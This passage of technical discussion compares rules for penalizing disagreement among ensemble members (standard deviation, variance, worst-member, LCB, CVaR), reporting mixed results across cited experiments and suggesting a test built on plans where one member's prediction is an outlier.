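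A constant that helps on one task can hurt on another. EfficientTDMPC's disagreement penalty helped a humanoid walk, but Evers reports in a master's thesis that it had mixed effects on a reaching task and that larger penalties made a simulated dog run worse. Tuning on similar tasks doesn't always find the best value. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues chose β = 1 on a separate set of scenes, but β = 0 did better when they later compared the rules on the test plans.

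These experiments don't establish a ranking of the four rules. The standard deviation performed better than the variance on Hopper but worse on HalfCheetah. The worst-member rule performed better than the mean in MRS.Q, about as well as the variance penalty in Coste and colleagues' experiments, and worse than the mean in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. None of the experiments compared CVaR with an LCB or the worst-member rule on the same ensemble.

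Another comparison on standard benchmarks might not settle the matter, because with only five members, the worst-member rule and an equally cautious LCB tend to give similar scores. A more informative test would include many plans like C and D, for which one member's prediction is much worse or much better than the others. The rules' scores differ most on these plans, and executing them would show how often the outlying prediction is correct.
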